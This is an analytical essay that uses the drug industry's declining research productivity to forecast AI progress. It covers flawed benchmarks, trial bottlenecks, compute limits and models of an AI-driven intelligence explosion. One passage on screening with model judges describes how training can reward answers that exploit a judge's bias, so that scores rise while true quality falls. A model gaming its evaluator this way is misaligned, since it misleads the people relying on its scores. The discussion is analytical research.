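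The best-documented problem is with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks that developers long used to compare their models. A computer grades each answer by running tests on the code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks during training. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September Epoch AI rated it as flawed.

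Because OpenAI examined problems that models tended to fail, the share of bad problems in the whole set is probably much lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined is 82, or about 16% of the full set. A benchmark with that many bad problems can still separate a good model from a bad one, but it is much worse at separating two very good models, because the problems that distinguish them are often faulty. A model that remembers an answer from its training may also beat one that solves the problem correctly in a different way.

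Zhu found signs of such exposure in six of ten benchmarks. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) averages out errors specific to one test, but it can't remove an error that all the tests share. If developers train their models on material that resembles every benchmark, the scores will rise together, so their agreement doesn't show that the benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure.

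Good benchmarks can become obsolete through their own success, much as good disease models do. A benchmark that a computer can mark reliably is also good training material, because a developer can reward the model for each correct answer. Once models master tasks like those in the benchmark, their scores are nearly perfect and no longer help anyone choose between them. Only the hardest benchmarks and those that are difficult to mark remain informative.

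But researchers can write a new benchmark in months and find out fairly quickly whether it is any good. Scannell and colleagues recommend calibrating a drug test by running it on existing drugs whose effects in patients are already known. AI researchers could do the same by running a new benchmark on older models and checking whether its ranking matches users' experience. The drug industry can rarely do this for the diseases that matter most to it, because those diseases don't yet have enough good drugs.

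### More code than finished software

Even a valid measure of coding skill doesn't show how much useful software people will produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

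If activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, releases per unit of activity fall by 54%. This resembles drug research, where chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many compounds a year but approvals stayed flat. The 180% increase in activity is the top of a range, though, so the gap between activity and releases is usually probably smaller.

The gap could have several causes. Programmers may accept more code that turns out to be useless. Or the code may be fine, but people may still need time to review it and decide what to build. Some of the extra work may also go into improving existing software or into unfinished projects. Only the first cause would suggest that the early tests are picking the wrong candidates, as they do in the drug industry.

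Whatever the cause, the amount of code written is a poor measure of AI's effect on output. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research should rely on finished results where possible. Scannell and Bosley observe that drug companies had a similar problem, because the number of compounds tested is easy to count and report to managers, while any figure for a test's validity is an educated guess.

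### Where answers are cheap to check

Mass screening works well when the test is good. In the simpler formula, if test scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true value, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the expected true value of the top-scoring attempt from 2.38 to 3.66. With a correlation of 0.2, it rises only from 0.50 to 0.77. Mass screening failed in the drug industry because the tests were poor, so it could still work in a field with good tests.

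Mathematics has some of the best tests of any field. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step. A developer can have the model attempt a proof 10,000 times and throw away everything that fails. The check very rarely passes a wrong proof, but it doesn't measure whether the theorem is interesting.

Tests are less reliable for software. A program can pass all its tests and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain, and the problems with SWE-bench Verified show that the tests can be wrong too. But programmers can write better tests, and users soon complain about bugs.

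Legal advice, business plans and research proposals are harder to judge. Developers can pay experts to mark the answers, which is slow, or have another model mark them, which is cheap but may reward the wrong things. A confident answer with a hidden mistake might score higher than a careful one that admits uncertainty.

More attempts can make this problem worse, because part of the best-scoring answer's score comes from the judge's errors. With 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.60, the winner's score exceeds its expected true value by about 1.0 standard deviation. With 10,000 attempts and a correlation of 0.39, the excess is about 2.35 standard deviations, even though the winner is no better. If the judge has a bias, such as favoring long answers, training may reinforce answers that exploit it. The model's scores could then rise while the true quality of its answers fell.

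### Where AI's tests could get worse

A fall in test validity like the drug industry's is most plausible if cheap models meet the demand for mathematics and software, and developers have to move to work that is harder to check. They might not notice the fall straight away, because scores on the new tests could rise as quickly as scores on the old ones.

AI research is another area where early tests are likely to pick the wrong candidates. An AI system can already write and run many experiments, but the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. A developer that automated the choice of experiments would have to reward its system for something it could measure sooner, such as a small gain on a small model. If the ideas that help small models differed from those that help large models, the system could test thousands of ideas and keep choosing the wrong ones.

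Suppose a developer tests 1,000 ideas a year with a correlation of 0.60, then uses more computing power to test 5,000. In the simpler formula, a fall in the correlation to 0.53 would cancel the gain. To detect a fall of that size, the developer would need to compare many small runs with full-scale ones, but it can afford very few full-scale runs.

There is less reason to expect such a fall in basic predictions of a large model's loss, or in work that a computer can check completely. Developers have also shown they will abandon a bad test. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified as a result of its audit, whereas cancer researchers kept using fast-growing cells for decades.

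A forecaster could compare benchmark scores with results that developers don't train their models to produce, such as finished software that people choose to download. A widening gap would suggest that the tests were getting worse, especially if people had enough time to review and release what the models wrote. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a large gap in coding, but a single study can't show whether it is growing.

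## Fifth test: does progress wait on slow, expensive trials?

Better early tests would send better compounds into human trials, but the trials would still take years. AI developers face a similar wait when they can check an idea only by training a very large model. In both fields, making the other steps cheaper helps less as the slow step comes to account for most of the cost.

The problem is milder in AI, because a training run takes weeks or months and developers have kept buying more computers for experiments. It is much less clear what would happen if the supply of computing power stopped growing just as AI systems made research labour almost free.

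### The bottleneck rule

Suppose one stage of a project takes a share s of the cost. If every other stage becomes free, the project still costs s times what it did before. With s at 70%, a budget then pays for 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times, as many projects. If the other stages become k times cheaper instead of free, the cost falls to

s + (1 − s)/k

If s is 70%, a tenfold saving on the other stages reduces the total to 73% of its original value, and a hundredfold saving reduces it only to 70.3%.

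Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that preclinical work accounts for only 7% of direct spending on a successful drug, and phase 3 for about half. Including spending on failed drugs raises the preclinical share to 27%, and including the cost of capital would raise it further, because the early money is tied up longest. The blog post *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* puts preclinical work at roughly a third of both cost and time.

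Making preclinical work free would raise approvals per dollar about 1.4-fold if it accounts for 27% of spending, or 1.5-fold if it accounts for one-third. At the old rate of decline under Eroom's law, either gain would have disappeared in four or five years.

The rising cost of clinical development can't be the whole explanation for Eroom's law, though Century of Bio calls it the main driver. If the cost of an approval rose 80-fold and preclinical work is now 27% of that cost, preclinical work alone costs about 22 times as much per approval as the whole process once did. Failed trials account for some of this increase, because each failure also wastes the preclinical work behind it. The evidence that trial costs have been stable since 2000 also suggests that any large rise came mostly before then.

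### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The rule assumes that the compounds entering trials are no better than before. AI-designed drugs test that assumption, because AI might both shorten the search for a compound and improve its chance of working.

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at the consultancy BCG analysed how AI-discovered molecules had done in trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that 80–90% got through phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% got through phase 2, which is close to normal, though the sample was small.

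The Business Times' *AI for life science*, an investment commentary from August 2026, gives the same ranges, so it probably repeats the 2024 analysis. It compares them with historical rates of about 52% in phase 1 and 29–40% in phase 2. According to the commentary, about 175 AI-originated programmes have entered human trials, and the FDA has approved none of them. It also forecast that 15 to 20 such programmes would enter final pre-approval trials during 2026, so the lack of approvals is partly due to timing.

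Suppose 100 conventional compounds enter phase 1. About 52 pass, and if 35% of those pass phase 2, about 18 are ready for phase 3. With 100 AI-designed compounds, 85 pass phase 1 and 34 of those pass phase 2. This yields nearly twice as many candidates for phase 3 but takes 63% more phase 2 trials. The number of phase 2 trials per success falls only from 2.9 to 2.5.

AI seems to have made compounds easier for the body to tolerate and process, although the high phase 1 success rate may also reflect companies' preference for familiar targets whose risks they already understand. There is little sign yet that AI is better at choosing which protein to target, which is the main thing phase 2 tests.

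Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that the developers went from choosing a target to naming a candidate in 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity improved, with larger gains at higher doses. That pattern is encouraging, but the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. The drug is now moving towards phase 3, according to Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development*.

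The developers saved about two years. If an average drug takes 12 years to develop, that shortens the process by about a sixth.

Which drug counts as the first AI success may depend on how AI is defined. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* describes a psoriasis pill awaiting an FDA decision. Its developers used Schrödinger's software, which combines physics simulations with machine learning. The company's chief executive says few people heard about it because Schrödinger wasn't calling it AI.

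### More candidates for the same trials

By the autumn of 2026, several people in the industry were warning that AI would produce more candidates than companies could test. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, says in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that companies already struggle to find enough patients. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) describes a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". One investor Primack and Rychlewski asked for the article expected companies to use AI for statistics and paperwork, and the costly work of recruiting and monitoring patients at hundreds of sites to stay much the same.

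Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist at Atlas Venture who believes in AI for drug discovery, made a related argument in October. According to Pearlman, Booth thinks AI design tools work best on targets researchers already understand, so companies will crowd around those targets. He counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. Those programmes compete for the same patients, and many of the resulting drugs will be no better than existing treatments. Booth expects the industry's productivity to get worse for three to five years before it improves.

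He compares this with a 2001 forecast by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey that sequencing the human genome would flood companies with unproven targets and raise failure rates. Research efficiency did fall in the following decade. But Scannell credits genetics with much of the recovery after 2010, so the same information may have reduced efficiency at first and improved it later.

Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while approvals have stayed near 50 a year. Formation Bio earns its money from drug development, so it has an interest in saying that development is the bottleneck. The figures are also consistent with the additional candidates being worse.

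Suppose hospitals can run 100 phase 2 trials a year and companies bring them 150 candidates a year. The queue then grows by 50 candidates every year. Companies can shorten it by dropping the weakest candidates, but only if their early tests can identify them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that better drugs would make trials much shorter, perhaps a year long. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its length. Even if a drug is almost certain to work, a company has to recruit patients and wait for side effects to appear. A trial can be shorter if the drug has a very large effect, because fewer patients are needed to prove it, but a one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that takes three years to develop.

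Asimov Press also points out that AI needs data from people to learn which drugs work in people. Slow trials therefore delay both the drugs and improvements to the AI tools.

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, gives a more cautious forecast than Amodei's. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks AI could cut drug development from 12 years to about eight within a decade. He also hopes it could raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%. That would reduce the number of candidates per approval from 12.5 to about 8.3. If each candidate cost the same to test, approvals per dollar would rise 1.5-fold, about the same gain as making preclinical work free. The actual gain would be a little smaller, because more candidates would reach the expensive late trials.

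### AI's largest experiments

AI's closest equivalent to a phase 3 trial is an experiment near the size of a frontier training run, which is the only sure way to check predictions made from small runs.

| | Phase 3 drug trial | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Years | Weeks or months |
| Cost | About $33 million | About $500 million |
| Recent trend in cost | Roughly stable | Up 3.6-fold a year |
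| What it tests | Usually one drug | Many changes at once |
| After a failure | Recruit new patients | Restart from a saved copy |

The shorter wait gives AI developers far more chances to learn. Over 12 years, a drug company can follow one project from start to finish, while a developer that trains a new model every six months can go through 24 generations. The developer can also stop a training run that is going badly and return to an earlier version, whereas a patient can't undo a year of taking the wrong drug.

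But AI's large experiments are getting more expensive, and the computation they use is growing faster than the world's computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computation in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips can support falls by 27% each year, or by about 80% in five years.

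The slowest step may then be building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Building a data centre takes longer than training a model, and AI researchers can't speed up local approval.

### Can cheap thinking replace computing?

If researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of AI research, the bottleneck rule implies that free labour would raise research per dollar only 1.5-fold. But this treats labour and computing as separate expenses, and cheaper labour can also save some computing. A better researcher can design a smaller experiment, notice early that it will fail, or find a way to make it run faster.

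The dispute is about how much. Tom Davidson examines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he labels a rough research note. A software intelligence explosion would be accelerating progress in which AI systems keep improving AI algorithms without any more hardware. The note uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

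Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress in AI software, K is the computing available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, whether from people or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures the importance of computing, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. With computing fixed at today's level, progress cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) times today's speed. If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed, even with an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers working on software.

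The table shows how much faster progress would be with more research labour and the same computing, keeping α at 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson was answering an objection from researchers at Epoch AI. They pointed to a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a software-driven acceleration would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson says economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15.

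Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from factories apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to equipment typically varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, so ρ tends to be closer to zero. Reorganising a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

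Davidson also argues that research needs computing only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the computation an experiment needs, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the same computers. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, but progress in algorithms did not slow.

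This is good evidence that developers can manage with fewer frontier-sized experiments, but weaker evidence that they could do without more computing, because total computing grew rapidly throughout the same decade. No developer has yet tried to keep improving its algorithms for years on a fixed set of computers.

Cunningham and colleagues give a further reason for doubt, citing evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate how this could matter with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, because the model is too small to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well increases capability to 10,000. In this case, automated researchers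 could make many discoveries that had no effect until someone built more computers.

Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds lower ceilings implausible. He argues that values in this range give similar speeds until labour has grown greatly, but with 1,000 times the labour, the speeds already differ threefold.

He pays less attention to α, which also matters. Under the usual assumptions, α equals computing's share of today's research costs. If pay accounts for a third of the cost, α is two-thirds, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, 1,000 times the labour would make progress only ten times as fast. The one-third figure is rough and comes from the cost of training models, so these results are no firmer than Davidson's. Still, a modest change in α can turn a very fast acceleration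 into a much slower one.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without new hardware. A forecaster can accept his arguments and still think that limited computing power would more likely than not prevent one.

### Can AI speed up its own research?

The biggest difference between the two fields is that AI models can help build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey for a 2026 safety document on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared models' research decisions with people's, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with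 50% for Claude models from 2025.

All three figures come from the company itself. People are poor judges of their own speed, and more code may not lead to more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold. The models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

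OpenAI increased the share of its research computing used for internal coding 100-fold. That increase measures an input, so it doesn't show how much research the company got in return. It also doesn't show how large the share is, since it could have risen from 0.001% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 10%.

Even if engineers really are four times as productive, research as a whole gains much less. If their pay is a third of the total cost, getting the same work for a quarter of the pay reduces the total to 75%, so each dollar pays for about 1.3 times as much research.

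If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research, with everything else unchanged, the best Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score should now be rising by about 30 points a year. It has risen by only 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, though AI assistance may have kept that rate from falling as discoveries became harder.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback could sustain an acceleration by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing. They follow one improvement around the loop:

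1. A model that scores one ECI point higher raises research effort by some percentage, x.
2. An x% rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about x%.
3. Each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

Progress accelerates by itself if one extra point leads to more than one further point. That requires x to be at least about 15.

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025 and a fourfold benefit by the time of Anthropic's survey. Spread over 16 ECI points, a fourfold gain makes x about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, each point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.35, then 0.2, until the effect fades. With a twofold gain, x is only about 4.4%, and the effect fades much sooner. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to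 sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold, the highest estimate cited, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and a 9% effect would be enough. But 9% is a generous estimate of x, because it treats a fourfold gain for engineers as a fourfold gain for research. The first objection makes the threshold easier to reach and the second makes it harder, so the result is better evidence about the present than about 2028.

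Tadepalli (2026) reaches a less settled answer in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by asking what kind of improvement AI research needs. One kind lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and the other lets it do more of the same tasks with each computer. Tadepalli argues that an intelligence explosion needs rapid progress in both. Without the first, the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research, and without the second, developers would have to spread a fixed number of computers across more and more tasks.

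If AI does half of all research tasks at unlimited speed and people do the rest, the simple bottleneck rule lets research speed up only twofold. In Tadepalli's model, people can move to the remaining tasks, and more work on one task can partly make up for less on another. With his main estimate of how far it can, the limit rises to about sixfold. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is tenfold under the simple rule and about 370-fold in his model. The limit depends heavily on how far research tasks can replace one another, which nobody has measured well.

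For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates a rate of return that must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. His estimates are 3.45 for expanding the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he draws values at random for the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws produce an explosion. That share ranges from zero among the draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% among those with the fastest.

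The 49% is too high to use directly as a forecast. Tadepalli's model includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but leaves out the limits that computing for experiments and training could place on progress. Adding those limits could only make an explosion less likely.

An acceleration could also be real but brief. Cunningham and colleagues cite the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. AI is likely to be good at improving such code because a computer can quickly measure whether it runs faster. But if the code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even perfect code can only double the speed. An AI system could use up gains like this within months and then have to wait for slower experiments on new model designs.

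Developers could answer much of this question without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A company could get better evidence from a randomized trial, giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing what they discover. If the two models were one ECI point apart, like Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the teams using the newer one would need to be about 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

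## Turning the comparison into a forecast

Research output equals spending multiplied by research efficiency. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

growth in output = growth in spending + growth in research efficiency

Growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of a quantity. From 1950 to 2010, the efficiency of drug research fell 7.4% a year, a growth rate of −0.077, while spending rose about 8% a year, a growth rate of +0.077. The two cancelled out, so the number of drugs approved each year stayed flat.

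This identity is only accounting, but a forecaster can use it to decide what to predict. A rising cost per gain doesn't slow progress as long as spending rises equally fast. If drug companies had frozen their budgets in 1990 and efficiency had kept falling at the same rate, approvals would have halved by 1999. Likewise, AI progress will slow only if spending growth weakens or costs start rising faster than they have so far.

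### A worked slowdown

For AI it is easier to count doublings of effective compute. The example below makes five assumptions:

1. The computation in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings.
2. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, which makes 3.9 in total.
3. At this pace, the best Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score rises 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles every four months.
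4. Progress on both measures is proportional to the number of doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.8 ECI points.
5. If spending stops growing, computation still grows 1.4-fold a year, because each dollar buys better hardware.

| | Computation | Algorithms | Doublings a year | ECI points a year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.9 | 15 | 4 months |
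| Spending stops growing | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 8 | 7.5 months |
| Algorithmic progress also slows | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.1 | 4 | 14.6 months |

Even in the last case, progress continues at about a quarter of its present speed, but the cases lead to very different forecast dates. Going from a 16-hour time horizon to a 167-hour one, about a month of full-time work, requires 3.4 doublings. That would take 14 months at the current pace, just over two years if spending stops growing, and about four years if algorithmic progress slows as well.

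The slowdown would also be gradual, because developers keep the chips they already own. Suppose chips last four years and a developer's purchases, measured in computing power, have been growing fivefold a year. If the developer then freezes its chip budget, its total computing power still grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, before settling at 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the first year would bring about 10 ECI points. A forecaster could easily mistake the start of this long slowdown for a mild one.

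### Which assumptions are weakest

Estimates of hardware progress range only from 1.35-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Most estimates of growth in training computation are four- to fivefold a year, but that narrow range understates the uncertainty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the 90% interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, and developers have published little about their training runs since.

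Algorithmic progress is the least certain input. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The 3.5-fold estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and has a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. If the true figure is 10-fold, spending matters less. Progress would then continue at about 10 ECI points a year, instead of 8, if spending stopped growing, and the time horizon would double every six months.

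The ECI can be used to check these estimates of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues found a relationship between computation and the index. By that relationship, a 15-fold yearly rise in effective compute should add 17.6 points a year, which is reasonably close to the actual rise of 14 to 15. With 10-fold algorithmic progress, the index should rise by about 25 points a year. This favours the lower estimates, although the relationship may be too steep if the larger models in the data also had better algorithms.

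A more serious problem is that the middle row of the table assumes algorithms would keep improving threefold a year after spending stopped growing, even though improving them takes experiments that need computing power. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, that experimental computing is the only input that matters. The logarithmic growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of computation. If computation grew 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, the time horizon would double only every 19 months, and the ECI would rise by about 3 points a year.

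The truth is probably in between. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving growth in computation cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model leaves out research by AI systems, which could replace some of the missing experiments.

The four-month doubling time may not last either. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the time horizon grows with training computation raised to a power of about 0.45. By that estimate, a 15-fold yearly rise in effective compute should double the time horizon about every seven months, which was the average from 2019 to 2025. Something else must explain the faster recent pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) suggests that training models to act as agents may be the cause, but warns that this could be a one-time boost. If the boost has ended by the time spending stops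 growing, the time horizon would double every 13 months in the middle row of the table and every 25 months in the last.

### Drugs or computer chips?

Drug research is one of many fields where research has become more expensive. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as percentage improvement per unit of effort and found that it fell in nearly every field they examined.

| Field | Yearly fall in productivity | What happened to output |
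|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | Transistors per chip doubled every two years |
| Seed yields | About 5% | Yields kept rising |
| US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% | Growth stayed fairly stable |
| New drugs, 1950–2010 | 7.4% | Approvals stayed flat |

The drug row uses approvals per dollar, so the comparison is rough. But research productivity halved about every ten years for chips and every nine for drugs. Moore's law held anyway because research effort on chips grew 18-fold. Moore's law is therefore compatible with research productivity falling almost as fast as it did under Eroom's law.

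The size of the fall in chip research productivity depends on which spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research was on semiconductors, and counted only that part, effort grew 8-fold. For Intel alone, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, it grew 347-fold. They acknowledge that missing some early spending would exaggerate the decline, so they included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

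In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object more fundamentally to Bloom and colleagues' assumption that each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

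The critics also object that the measure of progress changes from field to field. Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved for medicine because life expectancy has risen in a straight line, but they count percentage growth for crop yields, which have also risen in a straight line. If researchers choose the measure on which past progress looks steady, any growth in effort will appear as a fall in productivity.

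Guzey and colleagues then show how four assumptions could turn the 18-fold rise in chip research into a fall. The first restricts the count to semiconductor research, which gives the 8-fold figure. Adding the other three, which allow for new uses of semiconductors, less talented researchers and slower companies, brings research effort down to half its original level. They don't believe this result, and consider it implausible that the effort behind each doubling stayed constant. They argue that the 18-fold figure is fragile, and they are right. But two of the four assumptions, weaker researchers and slower companies, describe reasons why each doubling costs more. Adjusting for them matters when asking whether ideas are running out, but a forecast of how much money the next gain will take should include those costs.

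AI resembles chips more than drugs in one respect. Each generation of chips created new uses, and new customers paid for the next round of research. A better general model can also create new uses and bring in customers who fund more research. Chip research budgets had to grow about 7% a year after adjusting for wages, and the industry kept that up for more than four decades, an 18-fold increase. But at the 77% growth planned for AI capital spending in 2026, the same increase would take only about five years.

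Spending kept growing in both industries, so neither provides evidence of what happens when that growth stops. Economists' models can partly fill the gap. In the standard model, which Whitfill and colleagues also use, past gains make each new gain harder. Progress therefore lowers productivity, and productivity falls more slowly once progress slows.

Suppose chip companies had kept their research effort at its 1971 level. A forecaster who extended the productivity trend, a fall of 6.8% a year, would conclude that the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling only every 36 years by 2014. In the economists' model, it would have been doubling about every eight years, which is still a severe slowdown.

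The same model gives a rough estimate of when the last row of the slowdown table might apply. If efficiency and effort both now triple each year, and doubling effort doubles the pace of discovery, algorithmic progress would slow from threefold a year to 1.5-fold about a year and a half after effort stopped growing. If cheaper hardware kept effort growing 1.4-fold a year, the same slowdown would take about four years.

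### How to weight the precedent

The rate at which drug research productivity declined is almost useless for forecasting AI. Applying that rate, 7.4% a year, directly to effective compute would lower the forecast from 15 to 14.6 ECI points a year. The causes of the decline are more useful, because each would affect a different part of an AI forecast.

Cheap older models would reduce developers' revenue, which would slow the growth of their spending. A shortage of computing power for large experiments would slow algorithmic progress. Early tests that lead researchers to choose the wrong ideas would also slow it, though mostly in work that is hard to check. Reviews before release would mostly shift release dates, while limits on developers' internal use of models could slow progress itself.

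The forecast needs no separate adjustment for the low-hanging-fruit claim. Developers are paying more for each gain, and the current trend of 15 points a year already reflects that. A forecaster who lowers the trend because discoveries are getting harder, then lowers it again because scaling laws show diminishing returns, counts the same problem three times: once in the trend itself and once in each adjustment.

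Nobody has precisely measured how much each cause contributed to Eroom's law, and several of the causes overlap. We therefore can't calculate the share that came from causes also present in AI research and use it as a weight in the forecast.

A better method is to update the probability of a scenario using evidence about each cause. Suppose a forecaster looks only at developers' finances and estimates a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that spending growth will end within three years. Customers then start moving to cheap older models. If the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely when growth is about to end as when it is not, the odds double to 6 to 7, or about 46%.

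Frontier developers then cut their prices. Treating the cuts as new evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 63%. But if developers cut prices because they were losing those customers, both events have the same cause and the forecaster should stay near 46%. It is also easy to double-count evidence in the drug record, since good existing drugs both make trials larger and lead companies to work on diseases with poor early tests.

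The forecaster can then combine the scenarios. Suppose there is a 35% chance that the current pace continues, 35% that spending stops growing, 15% that algorithmic progress slows too, and 15% that progress doubles to 30 points a year. The average is about 13 points a year, which is close to the current trend even though there is a 50% chance of a large slowdown. It is therefore better to report the scenarios and their probabilities than the average.

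The forecast should also include some chance that the AI trend will break, because the drug trend flattened after 2010. One break in about 75 years suggests a chance of little more than 1% a year that such a trend will end. But AI spending could grow a hundredfold in five years, while the drug industry's spending per approval took about sixty years to grow that much. If trends break after a certain amount of growth in spending rather than a certain number of years, a break in AI could be about 12 times as likely in any given year. A single case can't show which is right. Better genetics probably ended the decline in drug research, and a new training method could similarly make AI gains cheaper.

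### Published forecasts

Toby Ord argues in general terms that exponentially growing inputs cannot last. Whitfill and colleagues estimate when a slowdown would happen. They took OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028, assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and applied their proportional rule.

In their forecast, a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because models reach the 80% standard later, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

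To check the rule, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both families and on several benchmarks, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The gains may have levelled off slightly in the largest models. When they allowed for that, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

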